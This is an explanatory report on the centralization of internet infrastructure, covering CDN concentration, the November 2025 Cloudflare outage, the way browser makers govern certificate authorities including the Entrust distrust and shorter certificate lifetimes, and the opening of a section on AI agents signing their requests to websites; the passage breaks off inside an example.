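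In *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralisation?*, a blog post about RFC 9518, Nottingham (2023) recalled being optimistic at first that standards could make a difference, but that optimism soon faded. A standard has no effect if nobody implements it, and centralization that engineers remove from one place tends to reappear in another. Nottingham later wrote the proposal for the IETF's working group on AI agents.

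### What counts as centralization

Nottingham defines an internet function as centralized when one entity or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" it. The function may be a protocol, such as the one that carries email, or a service built on protocols, such as social networking. The definition applies whenever a company has this power, even if the company behaves well or answers to a body that restrains it.

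The definition leaves out the problem engineers know best, a service that depends on a single machine or cable. They can usually solve that by adding spares, but a company that spreads its service over thousands of machines can still decide alone who may use it.

Nottingham lists six harms. Centralization creates an imbalance of power, because a company that handles everyone's communications can watch people or cut them off. It can limit innovation if newcomers need the company's permission to try something, and it can limit competition if customers have no suitable substitute. It can make services less available, because one provider's failure affects many people. It can produce a monoculture, in which a small flaw in widely used software does widespread damage. Finally, it reinforces itself, since a large provider can use its data to improve its service while denying that data to others.

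Centralization does not always cause these harms, and it can either improve or reduce availability. A large operator has more resources to keep a service running, but its failures affect more users. Small operators are less likely to fail together, but they may be slower to deal with a shared problem and may have more security holes in total.

### The panopticon and the chokepoint

Nottingham borrows two terms from political science to describe the imbalance of power. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, observe that many networks grow unevenly, so that a few points have far more connections than the rest. A state can exploit those points if it has legal authority over them and its own institutions allow it. It can gather information from whatever passes through them (the panopticon effect) or deny an adversary access to the network (the chokepoint effect).

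One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank transfers. According to Lawfare, US agencies used SWIFT data after the September 11 attacks to target organizations that funded terrorist groups. In 2012, the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks.

The other case is the internet, where American surveillance illustrates the panopticon effect. *Choke Points* (Farrell and Newman, 2020) describes how the US government coerced technology companies into sharing confidential information that passed through servers in the United States. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called this "a home game for us".

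Website certificates provide a later example of the chokepoint effect. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, major Western certificate authorities (CAs) left Russia. Russia tried to set up a state-sponsored CA, but the major browsers never accepted its root certificate, according to *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure* (Habib, Ruth and colleagues, 2025).

Russian websites lost access to only some CAs. They turned to Let's Encrypt and GlobalSign, and in 2023 seven large global CAs still supplied certificates to 99.7% of the sites most popular in Russia, a higher share than in any other country studied. The browser makers' refusal left Russia dependent on foreign CAs, but it may also have protected people from false certificates.

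Farrell and Newman write about states, but Nottingham applies their terms to companies too. A company may watch or exclude people for its own reasons or because a government with authority over it requires it to, so a company's promise to behave well is only partly reassuring.

### Functions that need a center

Some functions don't work without a central authority. A domain name should lead to the same place for everyone, so the domain name system needs one agreed list at the top. Network addresses have to be unique, so someone has to coordinate who gets which. Two people who want to chat typically need a third party to help them find each other, even if their messages then travel directly between them. Browsers need CAs to vouch for unfamiliar websites.

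In other cases, centralization is optional but useful. A large operator can often provide a service more cheaply. Let's Encrypt, for instance, supplies much of the web with free certificates on a small budget. Specialists may also handle risky work, such as card payments, better than thousands of amateurs would. A central organization can also enforce rules that a community wants, for example by moderating content.

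Nottingham says weighing these benefits against the harms takes judgment, but offers some guidance. Centralization is most worrying when few people consider it necessary or beneficial, when nobody can hold the central entity to account, when it favors companies that are hard to displace, or when it threatens the features that made the internet successful. By this standard, centralization under the same company can be easier to justify for some functions than for others. Chrome's requirement that CAs log their certificates exposed false certificates and had wide benefits. Its former rule that one of the logs must be Google's own was harder to defend, because it guaranteed Google a place in the system.

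### Three ways to spread control

Engineers often try to avoid centralization through federation, which divides a function among independent operators whose systems work together. Email is the classic example, but the work of fighting spam has pushed many people toward large providers. Federation also depends on operators wanting to connect. XMPP, a chat protocol, lets users of different services message each other, but many of the largest services that adopted it did not allow this.

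Distributed consensus replaces the central operator with a pool of computers that jointly maintain a record, as in a blockchain. An attacker might add many fake participants to outvote the real ones, so designers make participation harder, for instance by requiring a lot of computing or a financial stake. Control can still become centralized. Many cryptocurrencies have concentrated voting or computing power, and a few people may write the software that everyone runs. The Ethereum blockchain reduced its environmental impact through a change called the merge, which took coordinated effort and governance. Most people considered the coordination benign, but Nottingham points out that it was still centralized.

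The third approach, operational governance, accepts that a function has a chokepoint and puts a body with several kinds of members in charge of it. ICANN, which oversees domain names, includes governments, network operators and representatives of users. The CA/Browser Forum brings together CAs and browser makers. Nottingham considers this approach suitable only for very limited functions. Such bodies take work to run, outsiders may not accept their authority, and the companies they are supposed to govern can capture them.

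Each approach therefore moves some control to someone else. Federation gives more influence to the largest operators, distributed consensus to the people who write the software or hold the most votes, and governance to whoever dominates the committee. That may still be an improvement, because a committee with published rules and an appeals process is easier to challenge than an executive who doesn't have to explain decisions to anyone.

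Nottingham says standards bodies should not refuse to publish a protocol merely because it fails to prevent centralization, since almost every existing internet protocol would fail that test. They should make it easy to switch between providers, which requires standards complete enough to be useful without providers' private additions. Nottingham sees more promise in law, because governments can require companies to make their services work together, while standards bodies can only recommend it.

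### Two guidelines for intermediaries

An intermediary can make communication cheaper, simpler or more private. Nottingham advises that at least one of the communicating parties should take a positive action to involve it, and that it should be able to see and control only what its function requires.

The early web broke both guidelines. A network operator could insert a machine between a reader and a website without telling either of them. Even a machine meant only to store copies of popular pages could read and change everything that passed through it. HTTPS largely ended this. Now the reader or the website has to choose the intermediary, and machines that just pass encrypted traffic along can read only what they need to route it.

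But HTTPS also increased the relative importance of content delivery networks (CDNs). A website's owner chooses the CDN, which satisfies the first guideline. The second guideline is harder to apply, because a CDN can justify reading nearly all of its customers' traffic by saying its function requires it. The guideline therefore restrains a CDN only if someone defines that function narrowly.

Firefox's encrypted DNS is also hard to judge by these guidelines. The American users whose lookups moved to Cloudflare by default took no positive action, unless installing Firefox counts, though Mozilla could argue that it was acting for them. Mozilla's contract limited how Cloudflare could use the lookups, but Cloudflare could still see them, and the second guideline also covers what an intermediary can see.

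### How concentrated the web is

*Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) looked up the network addresses of a million popular domains in February 2026. Of the addresses with an identifiable owner, Cloudflare owned 40.0%, Amazon owned 16.9%, and the top five companies together owned 63.5%. These are shares of address records, not of websites, so a domain with four addresses counts four times.

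Amazon had 32.0% of the address records for the top 1,000 domains and Cloudflare had 14.5%, but Cloudflare was well ahead across the full million. Gundelach and colleagues suggest that smaller sites choose Cloudflare for its free and cheap plans. *A Handful of Companies Control the Majority of the Internet's Core Infrastructure*, a summary of research presented to an IETF-linked group in November 2025, gives Amazon and Cloudflare each more than 30% of popular domains. Its higher figure for Amazon may partly reflect a different choice of domains or way of counting them.

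For each of 150 countries, Habib and colleagues took the 10,000 websites that Chrome users there visited most and recorded which company delivered each site's main page. Cloudflare had the largest share in every country except Japan, where Amazon did. Cloudflare's share was 60% in Thailand, 29% in the United States and 14% in Iran. Between May 2023 and May 2025, it rose in all but four countries, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. In Brazil it went from 36% to 46%.

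Adding up the shares of the top few companies can hide important differences. In both Azerbaijan and Hong Kong, the top five providers had 59% of popular sites. But the two largest had 42% and 5% in Azerbaijan, compared with 33% and 12% in Hong Kong. Habib and colleagues therefore use a score that gives more weight to the largest companies:

S = Σ(a_i / C)² − 1/C

Here a_i is the number of sites that use provider i, and C is the total number of sites. The score is zero if every site has its own provider and close to one if all sites share one provider. Azerbaijan's two largest providers add about 0.18 to its score (0.42² + 0.05²), while Hong Kong's add about 0.12. Apart from the small final term, this is the index that US antitrust authorities use to measure market concentration. They consider a market highly concentrated if its score is above 0.18 and competitive if it is below 0.10.

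The average concentration score was 0.14 for website delivery, which is moderate, and 0.20 for certificate authorities (CAs). Websites could choose among tens of thousands of hosting companies, but the sites in the study used only 45 CAs. Seven of those CAs served 98% of the sites, and Let's Encrypt and DigiCert together served 57%.

Some of this concentration arises because a website owner's choice of one service can also determine who provides others. Hosting companies often have partnerships with particular CAs, and Cloudflare generally requires customers of its delivery service to use its DNS service too.

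A country with a low centralization score can still depend on another country's companies. Turkmenistan had the second-lowest score for website delivery, but Russian companies delivered 33% of its popular sites and local ones only 4%. American companies had the largest share in all but five of the 150 countries. That gives the US government the kind of legal authority over central points that Farrell and Newman describe, even where no single company dominates.

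An older study by Kashaf and colleagues, cited in *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (2021), estimated that 89% of the 100,000 most popular sites depended critically on an outside company for DNS, content delivery or certificate checks. If the three largest providers of each service failed, between 50% and 70% of the sites would be affected.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025

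The failure of Cloudflare's bot-detection system demonstrated this dependence on a large scale. Its chief executive explained the cause in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). Cloudflare scores requests by how likely they are to come from a bot. The scoring software relies on a file that lists the traits to examine, and a database query rebuilds the file every five minutes so that Cloudflare can respond to new kinds of bots.

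At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began returning duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past 200, the most the software could handle. When Cloudflare distributed the file across its network, the software crashed, and visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages.

Engineers were updating the database in stages, so at first some rebuilds produced a good file and others a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, and staff suspected an attack. They eventually stopped the bad file from spreading and restored an older one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were working by 17:06.

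Prince called it Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019, because most of its core traffic had stopped. The social network X was among the services that went down, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet*. Some customers were on older software that didn't crash but scored every visitor zero, which indicated a bot. If those customers had set up rules to block bots, Cloudflare turned away many real people.

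The failure closely matched a weakness that Nottingham had described two years earlier. Large cloud companies avoid relying on a single machine, but they generally run the same software everywhere and manage it centrally. Cloudflare had a good reason to update its whole network quickly, since attackers change tactics fast, but the same speed also spread the fault.

On December 5, 2025, another configuration change caused an outage of about 25 minutes. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a smaller failure, in which Cloudflare accidentally withdrew the internet routes of some customers who used their own network addresses. Cloudflare has since completed an engineering program to make configuration changes safer. A failure at Amazon's cloud service also disrupted many websites in October 2025.

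### Whether people can switch

A large market share does not prove that a company is doing harm. The company may offer the best service, and its customers may be free to leave. Nottingham accepts that concentration doesn't always indicate a competition problem and leaves courts and regulators to decide when a company has broken the law. Complaints about centralization can also hide a struggle between rivals. The American internet providers that opposed encrypted DNS, for example, stood to lose data about their customers.

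Nottingham's test is how hard it is for users to switch to another provider, or to use several at once. Switching can require time, money, expertise and coordination, and the user may lose features. If switching is easy, a provider's failure is temporary and manageable, and a provider that behaves badly will lose customers.

CAs do well on this test despite their high concentration score, because free, automated certificates make it easy for a website to change CAs. In a talk to the IETF, Habib and colleagues said having few CAs is not necessarily bad, because users then have to trust fewer organizations. Small CAs often struggle to meet security requirements. But most countries have few or no local CAs, so switching from one large CA to another may leave people there just as dependent on the United States.

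CDNs are a more mixed case. There are several large ones, and a website's owner can switch by pointing its domain at a different company. But an owner who also uses Cloudflare for DNS has to move both services and set up the new provider's security rules. During the November outage, which lasted about three hours, customers who were not already logged in to Cloudflare's dashboard were mostly unable to log in for more than two hours in total, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that had also failed. Some of them may have been unable to switch during the outage. Only customers with a second provider already set up could have avoided the worst of it.

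The test can also give different answers for a gatekeeper's customers and for the people it refuses.

| Gatekeeper | Can its own customers switch? | Can someone it refuses go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Yes, a website can apply to another | Usually, by applying to another |
| CDN | Yes, with some work | No, the website's owner chooses the CDN |
| Mail provider | Yes, but contacts need the new address | No, the recipient chooses the provider |
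| Browser maker | Yes, by installing another browser | No, visitors choose their browsers |

Gmail's users can switch providers if they dislike its spam filter, but a small sender whose mail Gmail rejects can't make the recipients switch. Nottingham recognizes this problem, noting that a small email server has "little recourse" if a large one refuses its messages. So a market can look healthy to its customers even when the people a gatekeeper refuses have no alternative. Customers might switch if a gatekeeper refused too many people they wanted to reach, but they may not know about the refusals.

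The same problem already affects automated browsers. Gundelach and colleagues visited 10,000 popular websites using automated versions of Firefox and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, each with and without a visible window. Of the sites on Cloudflare's network, 37.0% blocked at least one of the four setups, compared with 26.4% for Akamai (another large CDN), 16.3% for Amazon and 5.1% for Google. Cloudflare turns on bot detection by default for its free plans, so some website owners may be blocking automated browsers without having decided to.

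The researchers connected from a data center, which may have made them look more suspicious than home users, and they attributed only 82% of the blocked sites to bot detection. But the large differences between companies suggest that an automated visitor's access depends heavily on which network a website uses, which the visitor can't choose.

However, many sites that blocked an openly automated browser admitted the same software once it stopped identifying itself as automated. Chromium without a visible window identifies itself as "HeadlessChrome", and 798 sites refused it but admitted the ordinary version. When the researchers removed that label and visited these sites again, 75% of those that responded let the browser in.

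## How browser makers govern certificate authorities, 2017 to 2026

A website can replace its certificate authority (CA) fairly easily, but a CA that a major browser stops trusting has little left to sell, because visitors to its customers' sites would see a full-page warning. Browser makers have used this power to remove some CAs and to change how the others work. CAs vote on many of the rules, but browser makers have shown they can act without winning the vote.

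### Root programs and the Forum

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each run a root program and decide alone which certificate authorities (CAs) their software trusts. Google launched its program in 2022. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) reserves the company's right to act at its "sole discretion" and requires each CA to bring Chrome's users more value than risk. Google judges value mainly by how much those users rely on the CA's certificates, so a CA with few customers would presumably find it harder to stay trusted after a mistake.

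A root program doesn't always cover everyone who uses the browser. Apple doesn't let Chrome use Google's list on iPhones, so Apple's decisions apply there. An employer can also add its own CA to staff computers, and Chrome will accept that CA's certificates even if Google doesn't trust it.

The shared rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs meet the makers of browsers and other software that checks certificates. The most important are the Baseline Requirements, which include rules on how to check that an applicant controls a domain and how quickly to revoke a faulty certificate. The Forum's *Bylaws* require a proposed rule change to have a sponsor and two other members who endorse it. The proposal passes if two-thirds of the CAs that vote and half plus one of the software makers that vote are in favor. Abstentions don't count, and every organization has one vote. Website owners can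 join the discussions as "interested parties" but can't vote.

The CA/Browser Forum has "no regulatory or industry powers", so the browser makers' root programs punish CAs that break its rules. Google says nobody, including Google, can grant exceptions to the Baseline Requirements, and it adds stricter rules of its own. From March 15, 2027, every CA on Chrome's list must offer automated issuance and renewal for every type of website certificate it sells. From September 15, 2027, Google will normally trust no more than two root certificates per company.

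Google is also phasing out root keys more than 15 years old. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* sets the same age limit for root keys used for website certificates. It also sets the same removal date, April 15, 2026, for keys created in 2006 and 2007. Root programs can evidently make the same change without a Forum ballot.

CAs have to report even minor lapses in public. Google gave them until June 15, 2026, to state in their own policy documents that they follow its rules. Let's Encrypt knew about the deadline but missed it. A staff member who signs as aaron (2026) then reported the lapse for Let's Encrypt in Mozilla's public bug tracker.

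### Entrust's broken promises

Entrust was one of the oldest CAs, and its customers included large companies and institutions. Most of the errors that led to its removal were small. For example, 395 certificates it issued to an international organization had "NA" in place of a state or province, and 322 others had the wrong place of registration for the company that owned the site.

The Baseline Requirements give a CA either 24 hours or five days to revoke a faulty certificate, depending on the fault. Entrust repeatedly took longer, often because customers said they couldn't replace their certificates in time. In one case, eight customers objected to immediate revocation, some because they had frozen all changes to their systems for the end of the year. In 2020 Entrust at first decided not to revoke a batch of certificates that broke a Mozilla rule on signatures. After criticism it reversed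 the decision and promised never to make such a decision again and to make plans to meet the deadlines.

In early 2024 Entrust misread the rules for "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. It then deliberately kept issuing faulty ones and was slow to replace them. Mozilla judged the initial faults relatively minor but thought Entrust's response had made them much worse. It asked Entrust for a report with measurable commitments by June 7 and invited the public to comment.

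The comments on Entrust's report were harsh. One reviewer compared it with seven promises the company had made in 2020 and found several of them repeated almost word for word. Entrust set a target date of July 2024 for educating customers about the revocation deadlines, four years after it had promised to tell them about those deadlines. Others accused the company of charging extra for automated renewal while assuring Mozilla that it was encouraging customers to automate.

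A harmless error, such as a wrong entry in an address field, tests the same process for replacing certificates that a CA would need after a theft of keys. A CA that lets customers delay replacement after a harmless error might also let them delay after a theft. Ruining a business over such an error may therefore be less disproportionate than it seems.

### Four cutoff dates

On June 27, 2024, before Mozilla had finished its review, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. Hours earlier, Ivan Ristić's *Entrust in Trouble* (2024) had described the company's problems with several root programs. Ryan Dickson's *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (2024) gave Google's reasons and linked most of them to public incident reports. The reasons included violations of the Baseline Requirements (some of them willful), late and incomplete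 reporting, and a habit of blaming others. Dickson saw the same pattern in incidents going back more than six years.

The cutoff was originally October 31, 2024, but in September Google moved it to November 11 so that blocking would begin with the release of a new version of Chrome. Older certificates would work until they expired. Chrome used the dates in the public logs, which Entrust could not alter, to decide which certificates were older, and it later did the same with eMudhra. A site owner could delay switching to another CA by getting a new Entrust certificate just before the deadline, as Google acknowledged in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), but would eventually have to switch.

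In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson (2024), called the decision disappointing but disputed little of the evidence. He said that Entrust had misinterpreted the rules, that its attempt to fix the problem had caused further errors unrelated to security, and that it had given customers extensions the rules didn't allow. He also conceded that Entrust could have helped prevent the incidents by fully keeping its earlier promises. The company had moved its compliance staff into a larger team and set up boards to review changes.

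Mozilla announced on July 31 that Firefox would reject Entrust certificates issued after November 30. Ben Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, wrote that Entrust's new commitments did not differ meaningfully from the ones it had broken. Mike Shaver, a regular participant in Mozilla's discussions, agreed with the decision but asked why the date differed from Google's, since a site owner who tested in one browser might draw the wrong conclusion about another.

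The remaining two makers also chose different dates. Apple's *Changes to Certification Authorities and certificates* sets a cutoff of November 15, 2024, and extends the ban to Entrust's certificates for secure email and for company logos in mail programs. Microsoft (2025) set its cutoff at April 16, 2025, five months after Google's.

By then Entrust had given up most of the business. In 2024 it had arranged for another CA, SSL.com, to issue certificates to customers whom Entrust had vetted. Mozilla accepted this because SSL.com would be responsible for any mistakes. In January 2025 Sectigo, a larger competitor, bought Entrust's customer contracts. In *Sectigo acquires Entrust business*, Jeremy Rowley (2025) complained that nobody had announced the sale on Mozilla's public list. Sectigo's Nick France replied that Sectigo was not taking over Entrust's staff, systems or roots, and that Entrust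 now operated as a reseller.

Entrust shut down its website-certificate CAs in mid-March 2025. In June, *Announcement* (France, 2025) stated that Entrust was leaving the public CA business altogether and would hand some of its keys to Sectigo, so that people could still check the status of old certificates and signed documents. The transfer was complete on September 9. A few customers still needed certificates under the distrusted Entrust root, and Sectigo arranged to supply them for a limited time. Many of these customers were apparently using public certificates for internal systems, which France thought should not have depended on them.

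### From 825 days to 47

Because so many programs ignore revocation, browser makers have long pushed for certificates that expire sooner. The first version of the Baseline Requirements allowed certificates to last 60 months, and the limit later fell to 39.

| Date | Decision | Maximum lifetime | CAs: yes, no, abstain | Software makers: yes, no, abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Ballot 193 | 825 days | 24, 0, 3 | 5, 0, 1 |
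| September 2019 | Ballot SC22 (failed) | About one year | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0, 0 |
| February 2020 | Apple's own rule | 398 days | No vote | No vote |
| July 2020 | Ballot SC31 | 398 days, with other browser rules | 15, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 1 |
| April 2025 | Ballot SC-081v3 | 47 days by March 2029 | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 0 |

The 825-day limit was a compromise. A stricter proposal had just failed, and Let's Encrypt was the only CA that voted for it. According to Helme's *Ballot SC22*, the browser makers split, with Google and Mozilla in favor, Microsoft and the Chinese company Qihoo 360 against, and Apple abstaining. Chris Bailey of Entrust then proposed 825 days. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) records no votes against his proposal, and the limit took effect in March 2018.

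By 2019 the browser makers agreed with one another. Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed limiting certificates to about a year, with endorsements from Apple and Let's Encrypt. At the time, a CA could reuse its check of an applicant for 825 days and then issue a certificate valid for another 825, so a mistake could last four and a half years. The proposal would have cut this to a little over two. Its sponsors also argued that site owners forget how to replace certificates when they rarely do it.

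Entrust voted no. In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) objected that the sponsors had offered no comprehensive security analysis, and cited customer surveys by Entrust, DigiCert and GoDaddy. Of the 3,850 organizations that responded, 82% opposed the change. Most respondents replaced their certificates by hand, and some said they couldn't automate the work in their systems or thought it unsafe. The companies that ran the surveys sold certificates, and customers who disliked the proposal may have been more likely to answer. Still, these customers would have to do the extra work, and they had no vote. Bailey wanted a committee that included website owners to study the question.

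With 31 votes for or against among the CAs, the proposal needed 21. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records 11.

About five months later, at a Forum meeting in February 2020, Apple announced that its software would reject certificates issued from September 1 onward if they were valid for more than 398 days. Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020) warned that Apple might also stop trusting a CA that issued longer-lived ones. In *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, Adriano Santoni (2020) asked Apple to state publicly whether issuing them would violate its root policy, since its published notice didn't make this clear. A message to the Forum's public list, *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*, reported that Apple would treat it as a violation. A CA therefore couldn't safely sell two-year certificates even to a customer whose visitors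 all used Windows. In *One Year Public Trust SSL Certificates*, on DigiCert's website, Dean Coclin (2020) pointed out that Apple had acted unilaterally after the Forum had voted the idea down.

In July 2020 the Forum voted on a package of rules that individual browser makers had already adopted or planned to adopt, including the 398-day limit. This time the CAs approved it by 15 votes to 4.

The 2025 proposal came from Apple's Clint Wilson and went much further. The maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days on March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 days on March 15, 2027, and to 47 days on March 15, 2029. By then, a CA will be able to reuse a check that the applicant controls the domain for only ten days, down from 398 before the change. Stephen Davidson explains in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days* (2025) that 47 days is one long month (31 days), half of a 30-day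 month (15) and one day to spare.

In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), Wilson argued that a certificate describes the facts on the day a CA issues it and becomes less reliable with time. For example, a domain may change hands while the former owner still has a valid certificate for it. Shorter lifetimes would also make it quicker to abandon broken cryptography. The first reduction is already in force. According to SSL.com's updated *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*, the company has issued 198-day certificates since March 11, 2026.

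### What a CA's vote is worth

Website owners want certificates that work in every major browser, so the strictest browser maker effectively sets the limit. After September 2020, a CA had to follow Apple's 398-day limit or lose Apple's users, so the 825 days that the CA/Browser Forum still allowed when Apple made its announcement no longer mattered. The Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) describes the general problem that CAs had to satisfy the most restrictive parts of every root program's policy at once.

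CAs and browser makers can each block a ballot, but a large browser maker can impose a stricter rule even if the CAs vote it down. The CAs can't do the same with a looser rule that the browser makers block, because a certificate that browsers reject is useless for a public website. A small browser maker has less power than Apple or Google, because its users would probably blame the browser if it rejected certificates that other browsers accepted.

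The votes after Apple's announcement are therefore hard to read as consent. Of the 20 CAs that had voted against one-year certificates in 2019, seven voted for the package in July 2020, four voted against it, including Entrust, one abstained and eight did not vote. All 20 would still have had to obey Apple if the package had failed. Dimitris Zacharopoulos (2020), in *VOTING BEGINS*, supported the package on behalf of the Greek CA HARICA because it would align the different policies. But he called the 398-day limit controversial and stressed that HARICA remained committed to making decisions by consensus.

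Forum members had a practical reason to vote yes. Auditors checked whether CAs followed the Baseline Requirements, but not necessarily whether they followed each root program's extra rules. Once the Forum added those rules to the Baseline Requirements, CAs could work from one text and browser makers could rely on the audits.

The unanimous vote of 2025 is more ambiguous, because no browser maker had yet imposed a 47-day limit. But Google had been promoting 90 days, and browser makers had imposed a shorter limit in 2020. A CA that expected them to do so again had good reason to negotiate the timetable rather than oppose the change. Davidson writes that the proposal went through several versions and incorporated comments from CAs and their customers, so the CAs' participation may have given site owners a slower transition. Some CAs may also have changed their minds as automation spread, or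 seen a commercial opportunity. DigiCert, which published Davidson's article, sells tools for automating certificates and charges by annual subscription, so it doesn't lose money when customers replace certificates more often. The vote count can't show how much each motive contributed.

CAs' votes also matter when a root program later judges one of them. Google's first complaint about Entrust concerned violations of the Baseline Requirements, which Entrust had helped write. A CA would find it easier to dismiss such a complaint as one company's whim if Google had written all the rules itself.

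### The case for leaving it to browser makers

Website owners pay CAs, but visitors bear the risk of a false certificate. If browsers trust both, a site owner gets much the same result from a careless CA as from a careful one, and may prefer the careless one if it asks fewer questions. Browser makers have a reason to protect the visitors, who are their users. In the discussion of Entrust's report, Shaver said a CA's first duty is to the web's users, even when this conflicts with its business interests. Another participant doubted that CAs' shareholders, or the law in their countries, would agree.

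The evidence against Entrust was also unusually public. Anyone could read the incident reports, question the company's staff and check whether the sources Google linked to supported its accusations. Entrust had two chances to explain itself, and two root programs published their reasons for acting. A small sender whose mail Gmail files as spam gets nothing comparable.

Root programs can also act far faster than a Forum ballot, which takes at least two weeks of discussion and voting. Mozilla blocked eMudhra's compromised certificates within hours. Browser makers can use cutoff dates to remove a less dangerous CA gradually, so that the sites using it don't all break on the same day.

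### Appeals and other people's costs

The root programs' rules gave Entrust no independent body to appeal to. Google investigated the case, decided it and enforced the decision, and described its conclusion as "our opinion". Entrust might have sued, but a court would probably have been slow, and customers were likely to leave once they heard of the cutoff. Publishing the evidence lets others criticize a decision, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to overturn it.

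Google also runs its own CA, Google Trust Services, so it judges its own competitors. The same concern arose with Microsoft in 2025, when its CA reported that it had not revoked a group of faulty certificates within five days. A commenter asked how it expected to remain trusted after what had happened to Entrust. Entrust's record was much worse than one late revocation, so the two cases don't prove favoritism. But an independent reviewer would make it easier to believe that a root program would treat its owner's CA like any other.

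Much of the burden falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Entrust's customers had to find a new supplier, and shorter certificate lifetimes create work for every site owner who hasn't automated renewal. A company that has 200 certificates and spends an hour replacing each by hand would need at least 183 hours a year with a 398-day limit, and more than 1,550 with a 47-day limit, close to a full-time job. Automation removes most of that work, but some old equipment may not support it.

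Browser makers' decisions can affect even people who never open a browser. Many Linux systems and open-source programs copy Mozilla's list of trusted roots in a file format that has no standard place for a cutoff date. In *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, Andrew Ayer (2024) surveyed prominent users of the list and found that the vast majority would mishandle Entrust's removal. Most would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, and some would reject every Entrust certificate, including the older ones that Mozilla meant to keep working. He advised anyone running a mail server or a service that other programs use to replace their Entrust certificates early.

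Ayer also thought Mozilla's cutoff did little for security. Firefox relied on the issue date that the CA wrote into the certificate and did not yet require public logging, so a dishonest CA could have backdated new certificates with little risk of discovery. In the discussion that Rowley opened, several participants argued that the other software projects were responsible for the mishandling, since they could have kept their own lists. That is a fair point about Mozilla's obligations, but few small projects had the resources to investigate dozens of CAs.

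Chrome's plans for 2027 will have a similar effect. Some organizations also use website certificates to identify one server to another, with no browser involved. Google wants a simpler list of CAs, so from March 15, 2027, it will require CAs to use their roots on that list only to issue certificates that identify websites. These organizations will have to get their server-to-server certificates elsewhere.

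### The European Union's attempt to overrule browsers

The European Commission tried to put some of this power under public control. In June 2021 it proposed changes to eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification, that would require browsers to accept "qualified" website certificates and show visitors the site owner's identity. These certificates state which person or company is legally behind a site, and CAs need an EU member state's approval to issue them. The Commission wanted people to know who they were dealing with online, and the certificates had been of little use while browsers gave them no special treatment.

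Security researchers objected to browser makers losing their veto. Since any trusted CA can vouch for any website, a government that controlled or coerced one approved CA could impersonate foreign sites and read their visitors' traffic. The drafts also barred browser makers from adding requirements for qualified certificates. Critics feared that this would rule out Certificate Transparency, the public logging that exposes false certificates, and that browser makers would need a government's permission to remove a CA that had failed. In November 2023 several hundred researchers signed an open letter against the text, and Mozilla also campaigned against it.

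The benefit was also uncertain. In 2019, Chrome and Firefox had stopped displaying company names prominently in the address bar after research suggested that users paid little attention to them.

The regulation the EU adopted in 2024 kept the obligation but made concessions. A browser maker may take precautionary measures if it has substantiated concerns about a breach of security or the loss of integrity of an identified certificate or set of certificates. It must then notify the Commission, the national supervisor and the CA. If the supervisor investigates and lets the CA keep its approval, the supervisor asks the browser maker to end the measures. This gives a CA the outside review that Entrust lacked, and still lets a browser maker act first in an emergency such as eMudhra's.

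The exception fits a case like Entrust's less well. Google removed Entrust for years of missed deadlines and broken promises, not because an attacker had compromised particular certificates, and a supervisor might not accept that as a security breach. However, the regulation's preamble leaves browser makers free to choose how they secure domains and encrypt traffic. They can argue that they may therefore use a qualified certificate only to display the site owner's name, and rely on an ordinary certificate from a CA in their own root program for the encrypted connection.

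## How a website verifies an AI agent, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, engineers at the IETF have been working on a way for AI agents to use message signatures to identify themselves to websites. Visa has used the same method in a scheme for shopping agents.

### Why browser names and network addresses fail

The User-Agent header, which identifies a browser by name, is easy to copy and causes problems even for honest agents. Meunier and Major point out that an agent running on Chromium may have reason to identify itself as Chromium, so that pages display correctly, but also to let websites tell it apart from an ordinary browser. Gundelach and colleagues found that an agent can also lose access to websites by identifying itself honestly.

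A network address doesn't clearly identify an agent that runs on a rented cloud machine. The cloud company publishes a list of its addresses, and the agent's operator may also list one of them as the agent's. Little connects the operator's list to whoever is using the machine. An operator could buy its own block of addresses, but this is slow and expensive and requires specialist knowledge. The block may also have a bad reputation from its previous owner, a problem familiar to people who run small mail servers.

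An agent that works inside its user's own browser is even harder to recognize. Its requests come from the user's home address, carry the browser's usual name and may be made through an account the user has already logged in to. A website that blocks the address also blocks the user.

### A signed request, step by step

*HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), also known as RFC 9421, defines a general way to sign chosen parts of a web request. The signature can still be verified if intermediaries change other parts on the way. Meunier and Major's draft adds rules for automated visitors, including which parts they must sign and where a website can find the key to check the signature.

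Before the agent sends anything, its operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a directory, normally a file at a fixed location on the operator's domain. The private key stays with the agent or on the operator's servers.

Suppose an agent whose keys are at agent.example wants to look at a pair of boots on shop.example. It first puts together a short text, shown here in simplified form:

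```
method:   GET (fetch a page)
site:     shop.example
page:     /boots/42
agent:    agent.example
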